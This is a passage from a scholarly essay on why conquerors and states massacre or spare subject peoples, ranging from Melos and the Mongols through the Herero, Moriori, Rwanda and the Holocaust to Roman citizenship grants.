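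Western Australia's pearling industry also used Aboriginal workers, but its treatment of them came close to genocide. It took children, broke up families and cut people off from their country. Demand for labour seems to have protected a people better when the work let families stay together on their land.

Wolfe accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that settlers generally try to make natives work for them at first but soon give up, and he named Aboriginal cattle workers and Andean miners as exceptions. Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, argues that the theory's model was inadequate even for Australia, and that Wolfe's followers then extended it to the whole world. Wolfe and his followers also draw most of their examples from countries where settlers became the majority. In Kenya and South Africa, settlers wanted African labor as well as land, so they seized enormous areas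 and used taxes and pass laws to make Africans work on them.

The breadth of the word "elimination" is a bigger problem for predicting whether a people will survive. It covers both the massacre of the Yuki and policies that turned native people into citizens, so either outcome can count as evidence for the theory. Adhikari makes the more specific prediction that foragers are in most danger where ranchers have a large market and don't need the foragers' labour. But he doesn't think these conditions are usually enough to start an extermination. He thinks the immediate trigger was most often the foragers' resistance to losing their land and food.

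## Threat, resistance and surrender

Adhikari thinks resistance usually set off the killing on ranching frontiers, but being harmless doesn't guarantee that a people will survive. Conquerors have had reasons to kill people who posed no danger to them and to spare people who did. The Athenians argued about both kinds of reasons during their long war with Sparta.

### Mytilene and Melos

In 428 BCE Mytilene, the chief city of the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens and surrendered the next year after a siege. The Athenian assembly angrily voted to kill every adult man and enslave the women and children. By the next day many citizens regretted this, and the assembly met again. The historian Thucydides gives the two main speeches in *The Mitylenian Debate*. He wrote them partly from his own sense of what the occasion required, so they are better evidence of how Greeks reasoned about conquest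 than of anyone's exact words.

Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, argued that Athens ruled its subjects by strength, not their loyalty. He warned that if a city could win its freedom by rebelling and lose little by failing, every subject would rebel on the slightest pretext. He added that people who attack a neighbour without cause try to destroy him, because a victim who survives is more dangerous than an ordinary enemy. He therefore urged the Athenians to destroy Mytilene, which he said would have done the same to them.

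Diodotus replied that the Athenians should ask only how to make the Mytilenians useful, not whether they were guilty. He doubted that the death penalty would prevent revolts, since no city rebels unless it expects to win. The penalty mattered later, he argued, when a revolt was failing. A city that could hope for mercy would come to terms while it still had money to pay the costs of the war and tribute afterwards. One that expected death no matter when it surrendered would hold out to the end, leaving Athens with a long siege and a ruined town. He also pointed out that the common people of Mytilene had given up the city as soon as they got weapons. If Athens killed them along with the aristocrats who had started the revolt, common people elsewhere would side with their own aristocrats next time.

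Both men could be right about the effect they describe. Harsh punishment may prevent some revolts and prolong the rest. The better policy would then depend on how many revolts it prevents, which neither speaker could count.

Diodotus won very narrowly. A second ship, carrying the reprieve, set out about a day behind the one carrying the death sentence and arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the sentence. The Athenians still executed more than 1,000 men they considered the ringleaders. They also confiscated most of the island's land and assigned 2,700 plots to Athenian owners. The people of Lesbos went on farming the land for a yearly rent of two minas a plot. The rent from those plots came to 90 talents a year, or 540,000 days' pay for a soldier at a drachma a day.

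Eleven years later Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. In the translation that Fordham University publishes, the Athenian envoys offer to let the Melians keep their country if they become allies and pay tribute. The Melians ask to remain neutral and friendly instead. The envoys refuse because Melian friendship would be "an argument to our subjects of our weakness". They argue that other islanders would conclude Athens had left Melos alone out of fear, and that the weaker Melos was, the worse this would look.

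The Melians objected that an attack on one neutral would turn all the others into enemies. The Athenians answered that neutral states on the mainland felt too safe to prepare for war, and that restless subjects and independent islanders worried them more. The Melians twice broke into the Athenian lines during the siege, but eventually surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the men they captured, sold the women and children, and sent 500 colonists to live there.

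Melos could not have hurt Athens by itself, but the Athenians feared that its independence might embolden their subjects. Unlike the Yuki and the San, the Melians had an offer that would have saved them, and they turned it down.

### The surrender bargain

In the thirteenth century, the Mongols typically told cities across much of Asia to submit, pay tribute and supply men, and threatened to destroy them if they fought. Herat, in what is now western Afghanistan, submitted in 1221, and the Mongols killed its garrison but spared the townspeople. The city then rebelled. A Mongol army retook it in 1222 after a siege of several months and slaughtered the population.

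A conqueror who expects to attack more cities gains from a reputation for sparing those that surrender. Suppose killing the people of a surrendered city is worth 6 to him, because he takes their property and never faces a revolt there, while a siege loses him 10 in soldiers, time and damage. If he massacres a city that has surrendered, he gains 6 at once, but every later city will fight, and he will lose 4 on each, since he loses 10 in the siege and gains 6 from the killing. If he spares cities that surrender, he gains nothing from killing but needs no sieges. The massacre therefore leaves him better off only if he expects fewer than 1.5 more cities. If there is always a probability p that another city will follow, the expected number of later cities is p/(1 − p), so he does better to spare them when p is above 0.6.

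In this calculation, the conqueror has no reason to spare the last city after it surrenders, because no other city is left to persuade and killing its people is still worth 6. If its people expect this, they will fight. And if everyone knows which city is last, sparing the one before it gains the conqueror nothing, so that city should fight too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier city. Real conquerors seldom know where their conquests will end, and they usually have existing subjects to keep quiet, so the bargain can last a long time. A conqueror who values the people's labour more than their property will spare the last city anyway.

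The bargain also fails if the weaker side has nothing to offer except an easier victory and can't put up enough of a fight. If the losses from a siege are 5 instead of 10, the conqueror gains 1 by storming each city and killing its people, so mercy is never the better policy, however many cities remain to be taken.

Even a city that accepted terms was taking a risk. The Persian historian Juvayni writes that Merv, in modern Turkmenistan, surrendered to a Mongol army in 1221 after a promise of safety, and that the Mongols killed almost everyone, sparing about 400 craftsmen and a number of children. California had no single conqueror, so any settler could break a promise that another had made. Madley quotes an army captain at the Round Valley reservation who reported that white men had always told the Yuki they would be safe if they came in, then deceived and killed them, so the Yuki no longer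 knew whom to believe. The soldiers could not arrest white men outside the reservation, and Californian courts did not let Indians testify against them.

### Guerrilla war and mass killing

Surrender protects civilians even less when the fighters who depend on them haven't surrendered. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the water they swim in. In *Draining the Sea*, Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) tested whether governments kill civilians to deprive guerrillas of food, shelter and information. They examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000, using the common threshold for mass killing of 50,000 deaths within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had a lot of active support from the population or posed a major military threat to the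 government.

These findings support Adhikari's emphasis on resistance, but they also show that an individual's own harmlessness may do little to protect him. A farmer who has never held a gun is dangerous to the government if guerrillas can eat his grain, whether or not he gives it willingly.

Most of the peoples in this history faced foreign empires. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) compares his data on 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003 with existing data on interstate wars.

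| Share of states that | Colonial wars | Interstate wars |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted civilians | 76% | 31% |
| Committed mass killing, whole period | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Committed mass killing, 19th century | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Committed mass killing, 20th century | 20.6% | 6.9% |

MacDonald uses the same threshold, so small peoples are again missing from the figures for mass killing. Newer historical research has raised the count for larger peoples. Valentino and his co-authors found two mass killings in colonial wars after 1945, in Indochina and Algeria, while MacDonald found eight.

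Guerrilla tactics raised the estimated probability that a colonial power would target civilians by 18 percentage points, while the presence of settlers raised it by 61 points. The most common method was burning villages, which colonial powers did in 72 percent of cases. They destroyed food supplies in 45 percent.

MacDonald compares two wars that the British East India Company fought within ten years of each other. The Sikhs, who had a large modern army, met the Company in open battle in the 1840s. British officers praised their courage, exchanged prisoners with them and did not systematically burn villages or crops. The Santals of Bengal, a much weaker enemy, fought as guerrillas in 1855. The Company's governor general declared that they had "ceased to deserve mercy", and his troops destroyed their villages. The Company could beat the Sikhs by defeating their army, but the Santals had no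 such army and no established state that could agree terms for them.

Governments that kill civilians to win a war sometimes get the results they expect. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes a statistical study of every civil war between 1946 and 2006, which found that peace lasted longer after wars in which the government had committed mass killing. However, killing after a war had ended made new fighting more likely. The study adjusted for the fact that governments choose when to kill, but no statistical adjustment can do this completely. Downes, in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, disputes the common belief that indiscriminate violence always drives civilians towards the rebels. His main case is the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which the British defeated Boer guerrillas after moving civilians into concentration camps where thousands died.

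### The Herero

The Herero of German South West Africa were much better able to fight than the Yuki. In early 1904 the Herero numbered 60,000 to 85,000, and there were fewer than 5,000 Germans in the colony. According to Madley, Europeans had bought more than a quarter of Herero land, and traders were seizing cattle to settle debts before a legal deadline. In January the paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, ordered an attack but told his men to spare women and children. Within days they had killed 123 Europeans, nearly all of them men.

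The Germans could not win quickly because only 1,567 reinforcements had arrived by March, thorn bush hid the Herero fighters, and typhus killed more German soldiers than the Herero did. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to negotiate. He had warned Berlin that destroying the Herero would be an economic mistake, because the colony needed them to raise cattle and work for the settlers. Berlin instead gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who rejected the argument about labour and wrote to the general staff that the Herero nation had to be destroyed.

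On 11 August Trotha attacked about 60,000 Herero at the Waterberg, of whom only 5,000 or 6,000 were warriors. Most broke out to the east and fled towards the Omaheke desert. German troops killed stragglers, including women and children, and formed a cordon 250 kilometres long to stop the rest from returning. On 2 October Trotha ordered his men to shoot every Herero man found inside the colony and to drive back or shoot the women and children. By then the Herero were leaderless and dying of thirst, and Madley finds that there was no military need to pursue them. About 1,000 reached British territory.

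Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow objected that the policy was unchristian and impractical and would damage the colony's economy and Germany's reputation. The Kaiser lifted the order in December. The authorities sent the Herero who then surrendered to labour camps, where they also held Nama, another people who had rebelled. By official German figures, 7,700 of the 17,200 prisoners died, or 45 percent. On Shark Island, 1,032 of 1,795 prisoners died within eight months.

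Fear of the Herero explains the German war effort in the first half of 1904 much better than it explains the October order or the camps. Revenge and racism probably explain more of the later killing than fear does. Leutwein's argument for sparing the Herero as workers eventually prevailed, but this did not ensure that the men who ran the camps kept those workers alive.

### Destroying a future threat

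A dominant group may also kill harmless people because they could become dangerous later. Rome had beaten Carthage twice and limited its armed forces by treaty. In 151 BCE Carthage finished paying a fifty-year war indemnity. Its renewed prosperity alarmed Romans such as the senator Cato the Elder, who kept demanding the city's destruction.

When Rome prepared for war in 149 BC, the Carthaginians tried to save themselves by submitting. They handed over 300 children of leading families as hostages. The ancient historian Appian writes that they then gave up 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. The Roman consuls waited until after this to tell them to abandon their city and resettle about 15 kilometres from the sea. The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out until 146 BC, when Roman troops destroyed the city and enslaved about 50,000 survivors.

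If Cato feared Carthage's recovery, no concession that left the city standing would have satisfied him, because Carthage could not guarantee that it would never rearm after surrendering its weapons. Each concession also left it less able to resist the next demand, although it still fought for three years after disarming. The Romans may also have had other motives, such as plunder.

The Qing rulers of China fought the Dzungars, a Mongol people of Central Asia, for decades. The Dzungars submitted in 1755, but many joined a revolt within months. The Qianlong emperor did not trust a second submission and ordered his generals to kill the men who could fight. The nineteenth-century scholar Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed 40 percent of the population, Qing armies killed 30 percent, and 20 percent fled.

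### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had no record of attacking anyone outside their islands. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua banned murder after bloody fighting between earlier and later arrivals. His descendants kept the ban for centuries.

In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, reached the islands on a British ship. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* records that they came because they had heard the islands were good to settle and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance. The Moriori welcomed them and gave them food.

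The Moriori outnumbered the newcomers by almost two to one, and some wanted to fight. The Moriori account in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) describes a council at which 1,000 people debated for three days. The elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law, and the council decided to offer peace and share the land. The deed dates this meeting to March 1836, after the killing had begun, but the Act places the elders' appeal before the main attacks.

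The invaders killed about 300 Moriori, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori and Moriori claims against the Crown, found that the owners forced their slaves to do extreme labour and for a time killed them at whim. Verdon reports that the owners also forbade their slaves to marry or have children. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but its officials did nothing about the slavery until the late 1850s. By 1870 just under 100 Moriori lived there, and by 1901 only 31. The killings of 1835 and 1836 therefore account for less than a fifth of the decline up to 1870. Most of the decline came later, through deaths in slavery, the lack of births, and the removal of some Moriori to New Zealand.

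This history is still disputed. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, the islands' present-day Māori tribe, questioned the accuracy of the summary in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*. The committee examining the bill kept the summary as a fair account of what the Moriori and the Crown had agreed.

The invaders wanted land and labour, and neither motive depended on fearing the Moriori. Killing also strengthened their claim to the islands because, under Māori custom, conquest followed by occupation gave rights to land. In 1870 a New Zealand court accepted this reasoning and awarded the invaders more than 97 percent of the land.

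Nunuku's law did not protect the Moriori, and their reputation for peace helped attract the invasion. It is much harder to judge whether fighting would have saved them. They outnumbered the invaders but had no experience of war, while the invaders had guns and had lived through years of tribal fighting. The Melians fought, and Athens killed all the men it captured, whereas five sixths of the Moriori survived the first attacks.

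### As the gap in power widens

As a dominant group grows stronger, it has less to fear from a weaker one, but it can also remove that danger more easily. Suppose that a subject people has a 5 percent chance of revolting, and that a revolt would inflict a loss of 1,000 units on its rulers. The expected loss is 50. If killing the people would mean a loss of 100, the rulers do better to live with the risk. Now suppose that new weapons reduce the chance of a revolt to 0.5 percent and the loss from killing to 2. The expected loss from a revolt is only 5, but rulers who have no use for the people's labour would now gain by killing them, even though the people are a tenth as dangerous as before.

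Better weapons also make it cheaper to guard people. Diodotus advised Athens to watch its subjects closely before they revolted instead of punishing them afterwards. But rulers have to pay for guards every year, while a massacre removes the danger permanently. Their choice depends on how far ahead they look and whether they get anything from the people they guard.

Adelman argues in *Dark Impulses or Rational Calculation?* that overwhelming power is crucial to mass killing, whatever the killers' motive. MacDonald's comparison of colonial and interstate wars is consistent with this, though the two kinds of war differed in many ways besides the balance of power. Valentino and his colleagues found more mass killing where guerrillas posed a greater threat. These results are compatible if the people most at risk are strong enough to frighten a dominant group but too weak to make killing them difficult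 or dangerous. The Herero were in this position by August 1904.

The security motive disappears only when the weaker people could never do any harm, either directly or by encouraging others. A dominant group with no rivals and no other subjects would have no reason to make an example of anyone, as Athens did of Melos. It would also have no reason to build a reputation for mercy, and a people it could defeat without losses or effort could not bargain by offering to surrender.

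## Who counts as a member of the community

Cleon and Diodotus disagreed about how harshly to punish Mytilene, but both wanted the punishment to influence other cities. Political scientists often explain violence against civilians similarly, as a way to scare people out of helping the enemy. Scott Straus, who studies political violence in Africa, thinks this can't explain genocide, because killing a whole group leaves nobody in it to deter. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2016), an interview about his 2015 book of that name, he argues that leaders turn to genocide when they see a group as a threat and believe they can neither change it by force nor contain it in one area.

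Leaders who face similar rebellions don't all reach that conclusion. Straus traces much of the difference to a country's founding narrative, meaning its leaders' idea of who makes up the core political community, what its main goals are and who should hold power.

### Crises that stopped short of genocide

Researchers who compare only genocides find that the countries had wars, poverty and ethnic prejudice. Many countries with all three never have a genocide, so theories based on these features predict far more genocides than occur. Straus therefore studied both crises that became genocides and crises that could have but didn't. Harff had compared 126 crises statistically, while Straus examined five African countries in detail and interviewed political elites in several of them.

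In his theory, an intense war makes leaders feel threatened and makes the public more willing to accept mass violence. The founding narrative influences whether leaders see only the rebels as the enemy or their whole ethnic group. Even leaders who blame the whole group may hold back if violence would ruin the economy, or fail because they don't control the territory where the group lives. Leaders also need local allies, who identify victims among their neighbours and often do the killing.

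| Country | Core community in the founding narrative | Armed threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | The Hutu majority | A mainly Tutsi rebel army, from 1990 | Genocide, with at least 500,000 dead |
| Sudan | Arabs and Muslims | Rebels in Darfur, from 2003 | 100,000 to 400,000 dead in Darfur |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Many ethnic groups, with room for immigrants | Rebels who held the north, from 2002 | Massacres, but no genocide |
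| Mali | Many ethnic groups | Repeated Tuareg rebellions | Massacres, followed by a settlement in the 1990s |
| Senegal | Many ethnic and religious groups | A small separatist rebellion, from 1982 | A long war with relatively few deaths |

The founding narratives match the outcomes in all five countries, but a trait assigned by coin toss would do so one time in 32. If a researcher considered a dozen unrelated traits, the chance that at least one matched all five outcomes by luck would be about one in three. The theory therefore depends heavily on whether historical evidence shows that leaders in these countries acted on their narratives.

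### Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire

*Retreating from the Brink* (Straus 2012) compares these two crises most closely. Rwanda's rulers after independence in 1962 presented their government as the victory of the Hutu majority over a Tutsi monarchy. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, an army consisting mostly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. In 1992 the Rwandan army's general staff circulated a document that defined the main enemy as extremist Tutsi "inside or outside the country" who had never accepted the Hutu revolution of 1959. Tutsi civilians who had no contact with the rebels could now be suspected of being part of the invasion.

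On 6 April 1994, attackers whose identity remains disputed shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Hutu extremists murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, the next day and took over the government. Over about 100 days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed most of the Tutsi in the country.

Côte d'Ivoire's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny (1960–1993), encouraged people from the north of the country and from neighbouring states to settle in the south and grow cocoa. By the 1998 census, foreigners were about a quarter of the population. His successor promoted a narrower idea of who was truly Ivorian, and in 2002 northern soldiers rebelled and seized half the country. Death squads killed opponents of the government in Abidjan, the largest city. In October 2002 the French newspaper *Le Monde* wrote of the "spectre of Rwanda", and in 2004 the United Nations' adviser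 on genocide issued a statement about the country.

President Laurent Gbagbo eventually accepted a peace agreement and made the rebels' leader his prime minister in 2007. Fighting resumed when Gbagbo refused to leave office after losing the 2010 election, and about 3,000 people died. One of his ministers told supporters to put up roadblocks and report strangers in their neighbourhoods. Ivorian leaders had exclusionary ideas to draw on, but Straus argues that Houphouët-Boigny's older narrative still limited how far they would go.

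Cocoa gave Côte d'Ivoire's leaders another reason to stop. The country was the world's largest producer, and the government depended on the crop for revenue. Northerners and immigrants did much of the work of growing it, so killing or expelling them would have endangered that revenue. Straus (2016), in *Fundamentals of Genocide and Mass Atrocity Prevention*, suggests that escalation threatens a government's income more in economies that depend on some kinds of farming, manufacturing or tourism than in those that export oil or minerals. This is close to the prediction of Esteban and colleagues that wealth is dangerous when few workers are needed to produce it. But Rwanda also depended on farm exports, mainly coffee and tea, and its leaders accepted an economic collapse. Rwanda's coffee growers were mostly Hutu, so killing the Tutsi did not remove most of the people who produced the crop.

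The two countries differed in other ways that could explain the outcomes. France had thousands of troops in Côte d'Ivoire, and United Nations peacekeepers joined them in 2004. Two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force there from about 2,500 to 270. The Ivorian government could not reach most of the northerners living in the north, while Rwanda had an unusually well-organised state with officials in every village. Straus counts control of territory among his restraints, so these facts fit his theory, but they make it hard to say how much the founding narrative contributed.

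### Sudan, Mali and Senegal

Sudan and Mali both faced rebellions in remote regions, from people whom outsiders often distinguish by colour and way of life. Sudan's governments had presented the country as Arab and Muslim since independence. The victims in Darfur were Muslims but not Arabs, and Straus thinks this made it easier for leaders to treat them as outsiders once the rebels gained ground in April 2003. The government had already committed atrocities in its war against the largely non-Muslim south, and nobody had punished it. A United Nations commission concluded in 2005 that Sudan had no policy of genocide in Darfur, although Straus classes the killing there as genocide.

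Malian governments also used serious violence against Tuareg civilians, in the 1960s and again in the early 1990s. But the elected government that took office in 1992 kept negotiating even after new massacres in 1994, and in 1996 the two sides burned about 3,000 weapons in Timbuktu. The narrative of a plural Mali that Straus describes is one plausible reason the government kept negotiating. Another is that Mali was poor, relied on foreign aid and had a small army in a very large desert. When Tuareg rebels rose again in 2012, the army lost all of the north, so it had little opportunity to attack civilians there.

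Mali has become a less encouraging example since Straus's book appeared. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura, according to United Nations investigators. Many of the dead were Fulani, an ethnic group that soldiers often associate with jihadist rebels. Officers who had seized power in coups then ran the country, and a founding narrative may not bind rulers who reject the politicians who upheld it.

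Senegal is weaker evidence because the separatists in its southern Casamance region never came close to defeating the government. The country's leaders might have avoided mass killing for that reason alone, whatever they thought about the nation.

### Germany's Jewish workers

The five African cases do not show whether leaders would kill people they needed. Germany did so in the Second World War, while it was desperately short of labour. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked the ministry in Berlin whether he should kill all the Jews in his territory "regardless of age, sex, and economic requirements" (*Exchange Of Letters Between Reichskommissar Lohse and the Ministry*, 1941). He supported removing the Jews, but noted that the armed forces wanted skilled workers for the arms industry. The ministry replied in December that, in principle,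 "economic considerations are not to be taken into account". It told him to settle any further questions with the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the police and the camps.

A month later, at the Wannsee conference on the murder of Europe's Jews, the SS leader Reinhard Heydrich presented labour as part of the killing. *The Holocaust Chronicle* quotes his prediction that many of the Jews put to work in the east would "undoubtedly be eliminated by natural causes". On 19 July 1942 his superior, Heinrich Himmler, ordered the "resettlement" of all Jews in the General Government, the main part of occupied Poland, by the end of the year. This meant sending most of them to death camps. The order, published in *The "Final Solution"*, exempted only those held in five collection camps. Himmler justified it partly on grounds of the "security and cleanliness" of the German Reich.

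The army's commander in the General Government, General Curt von Gienanth, protested that September. His memorandum, translated as *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production*, counted 300,000 Jews among just over a million industrial workers, including about 100,000 skilled ones. Of the 22,700 people private firms employed to recondition uniforms, 22,000 were Jews. One Jewish firm of 168 workers made the metal parts on which all harness production in the General Government and Ukraine depended. Gienanth expected that removing the Jewish workers immediately would cut arms production by 25 to 100 percent, depending on the firm, and vehicle repairs by about 2,500 a month. Training replacements would take from several months to a year. He asked for the SS to take the workers gradually, as others learned their jobs, but did not ask for their lives to be spared.

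Himmler answered on 9 October 1942, in a letter published in *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust*. He said he would put the Jewish tailors, furriers and shoemakers into SS camps and guarantee the army's supply of clothing. Jews working in real arms factories would be moved into closed workshops and then into a few large camps, while Poles replaced as many of them as possible. He threatened anyone who used armaments as an excuse to protect Jews or their own businesses. He wrote that even the Jews in the last camps were "some day to disappear", as Hitler wished.

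This settled the argument in the SS's favour, though it let some workers live longer. On 3 and 4 November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews at camps in the Lublin district, most of them forced labourers. The ghetto at Łódź, which had become a large supplier of the German army, survived until August 1944, when the Germans sent most of the remaining inhabitants to Auschwitz. Some people survived the war because they had been useful at the right time, but the regime didn't intend usefulness to save them.

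Several historians nevertheless give economic motives a large part in the Holocaust. Susanne Heim says in *An interview with Dr. Susanne Heim* (1998) that she and Götz Aly began their work dissatisfied with antisemitism as the central explanation, and found that German planners in Poland were preoccupied with poverty and "over-population". Christian Gerlach links the murders to shortages of food, housing and labour, and the historian Christopher Browning calls his case strong in a review of his book. In 1942 Germany wanted more food from occupied Poland, and its officials regarded Jews without work as mouths to feed.

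This helps explain why the Germans usually murdered people without work first, but German policy had put many of them out of work. In September 1941 the Warsaw ghetto held about 173,000 people of working age, and at most 60,000 of them had jobs. A shortage of food also can't explain the murder of the harness makers, whom the army wanted to keep feeding.

Soviet prisoners of war are a useful comparison with Jews because the Nazis despised both. About 2 million of the 3.3 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured in 1941 were dead by early 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. Germany then decided it needed prisoners as workers, and their death rate fell, although it remained terrible. The murder of Jews accelerated that same year. The demand for labour changed the treatment of Soviet prisoners, whose people Nazi leaders meant to rule and exploit, much more than the treatment of Jews,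 whom they meant to eliminate.

### Dehumanisation

A common explanation for such killing is that perpetrators stop seeing their victims as human, which removes their usual reluctance to harm people. In a 1975 experiment, Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson told students to supervise another group and punish its bad decisions with electric shocks, which the students didn't know were fake. The students chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone call the group "an animalistic, rotten bunch". The insult mixes two ideas, though, because "rotten" accuses the victims of bad character, which an animal can't have.

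The historical evidence is similarly mixed. In *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022), Landry, Orr and Mere analysed how Nazi propaganda described the minds of Jews. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists credited Jews less and less with human thoughts and feelings, as the theory predicts. After the mass killing began, however, they wrote more about Jews' capacity to plan and act. To present Jews as dangerous conspirators, they had to attribute human minds to them.

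Perpetrators have often treated victims as people who deserved punishment. In Vienna in 1938, Nazis made Jews scrub the streets in front of jeering crowds, a humiliation that would have been pointless if the Nazis had thought Jews could feel no shame. The Queensland farmer who shot Aboriginal men as cattle killers was accusing them of a crime. British officials said the Santals no longer deserved mercy, which suggests the officials believed they once had.

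Rai, Valdesolo and Graham tested this objection in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017). Describing a victim in dehumanising terms made participants more willing to harm him for money, but no more willing to harm him for doing something immoral, apparently because people who want to punish someone want him to understand what is happening. Participants only imagined causing injuries, so the result may not apply to real massacres. If it does, dehumanisation should matter most when a dominant group kills for convenience, as settlers did for pasture, and least when it kills from revenge.

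Many of Rwanda's killers did not need to hate Tutsi or believe they were animals. Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and found that wartime fear and pressure from other Hutu explained their participation better than ethnic hatred did, though the prisoners had reason to blame circumstances. Propaganda also contributed. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could and couldn't receive the extremist radio station RTLM, and estimated in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) that its broadcasts caused about 10 percent of the participation in the killing. RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches, but it also warned listeners that Tutsi were coming to kill them and said that the government supported the killing, so the estimate can't show which message mattered.

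Straus makes a related objection to hatred as a cause. Prejudice is common and lasts for generations, while genocides are rare and start at particular times. Bosnia was the most integrated republic of the former Yugoslavia, but it had the worst violence. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge invented one of their main categories of victims, the "new people", who were mostly educated or from the cities.

### Ideology after threat and interest

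Perhaps leaders kill for power or security and choose an ideology afterwards to justify the killing. The historian Hans Mommsen held that every ruler finds a "more or less convincing ideological justification" for violence, and that the breakdown of law and institutions matters more. He didn't deny that antisemitism played a role in the Holocaust. Yehuda Bauer gave antisemitism much more weight in an interview with Yad Vashem (1998), but added that there was nothing genetically German about what happened. Straus concedes part of Mommsen's point, because almost all political leaders claim some vision of the nation, so having an ideology doesn't by itself distinguish those who kill.

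Disputes within the dominant group are the best evidence that ideology was more than a justification. Gienanth and Himmler were fighting the same war and had the same figures on Jewish labour. In South West Africa, Leutwein wanted to negotiate with the Herero, while Trotha wanted to destroy them. The threat and the value of labour were the same for both men in each pair, so something else must explain their disagreement. Their jobs may explain some of it, since a governor, unlike a general, has to run the colony after the war.

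Ideology also affects how large a threat seems. If rulers would lose 1,000 in a revolt and 100 by killing the minority that might revolt, a 5 percent chance of revolt means an expected loss of 50, so they lose less by sparing the minority. A leader who believes that every member is a secret rebel might put the chance at 20 percent, which raises the expected loss to 200 and makes killing the smaller loss. Another leader might share that fear but regard the minority as fellow citizens, whose deaths would be a loss of 500 to the nation. Killing them would then mean a loss of 600, so he would spare them.

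A study that controls for how threatened leaders *felt* would therefore remove part of ideology's effect and understate its importance. Harff's and Hazlett's studies found that exclusionary ideology helped predict genocide even among countries already in crisis, but their measure of ideology was crude. In a review of *Making and Unmaking Nations*, Staniland (2016) says Straus showed that genocide has ideological foundations, but that these lead to killing only when the situation also pushes leaders to escalate.

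Simon Turner's review, *Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations* (2018), praises the use of cases without genocide but complains that Straus seems to take his interviews with the elite at face value. A politician who avoided a massacre out of weakness would prefer to credit his country's tolerance. Turner adds that Straus acknowledges this problem but still uses the statements as facts. He also thinks anthropologists already knew that such violence draws on stories about "us" and "them". Straus is more cautious in his advice on interpreting speeches. He says that leaders aren't always truthful and that researchers disagree about whether hate speech causes violence, but that it can still reveal what leaders are preparing to do.

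Turner's objection applies less to forecasts and to statements that leaders make before a crisis. In early 2016 Straus said that Myanmar looked more at risk of genocide than the Central African Republic, because a collapsing state can't easily organise killing on that scale. Myanmar's army began its attacks on the Rohingya later that year, and Goldsmith and Butcher had left the country off their list for that period. Myanmar's law already excluded the Rohingya from citizenship, and several of its politicians and religious leaders had encouraged hostility towards them. Straus's forecast followed from the theory, though one good forecast can't validate it.

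A people can lose its place in the community. Jews throughout Germany had equal rights as citizens from 1871, and about 100,000 served in its armed forces during the First World War. The Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship in 1935.

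## Turning defeated peoples into citizens or allies

A state can also broaden who counts as a member. Over several centuries, Rome gave citizenship to peoples it had conquered, including the descendants of some who had nearly destroyed it.

### How Rome absorbed the conquered

Rome first made defeated peoples its allies. As it defeated the other peoples of Italy, mostly between 340 and 260 BCE, it usually took some of their land and made them promise soldiers for its wars, so each victory enlarged the army available for the next war. The allies paid no regular tribute and kept running their own towns. Coşkun (2009), in *Civitas Romana and the inclusion of strangers in the Roman Republic*, attributes Rome's rise as much to how it used foreign resources as to its own military strength.

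Some Latin cities received citizenship soon after Rome defeated them in 338 BCE, but most of Rome's Italian allies were still fighting for it as foreigners in 91 BCE, when many revolted. Rome won the resulting Social War partly by offering citizenship to communities that stayed loyal or stopped fighting, and soon all free people in peninsular Italy had it. This grant was a concession to people who supplied at least half of Rome's soldiers, although Claudius and later writers presented such grants as Roman generosity.

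Outside Italy the process was slower. *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE* (Lavan 2016) identifies five main routes to citizenship in the provinces. Non-citizen soldiers earned it after 25 years of service, or usually 26 in the fleet, and until 140 CE their children received it too. In towns with a privileged status called the Latin right, men who held local office became citizens along with some of their relatives. Emperors granted citizenship to individuals and sometimes to whole communities, and Roman citizens could pass it to slaves they freed. The first two routes gave young men a reason to fight for Rome and local notables a reason to govern on its behalf.

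By 14 CE about 4 to 7 percent of free provincials were citizens, many of them Italian settlers and their descendants. No census survives for the next two centuries, so Lavan built a model with 41 uncertain quantities, such as the size of the army and the number of slaves, and set the widest plausible range for each. He ran the model 50,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The most extreme assumptions gave a citizen share of 7 or 85 percent in 212 CE, but 95 percent of the runs gave a share between 15 and 33 percent. *The Army and the Spread of Roman Citizenship* (2019) estimates that 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and their children gained citizenship through the army.

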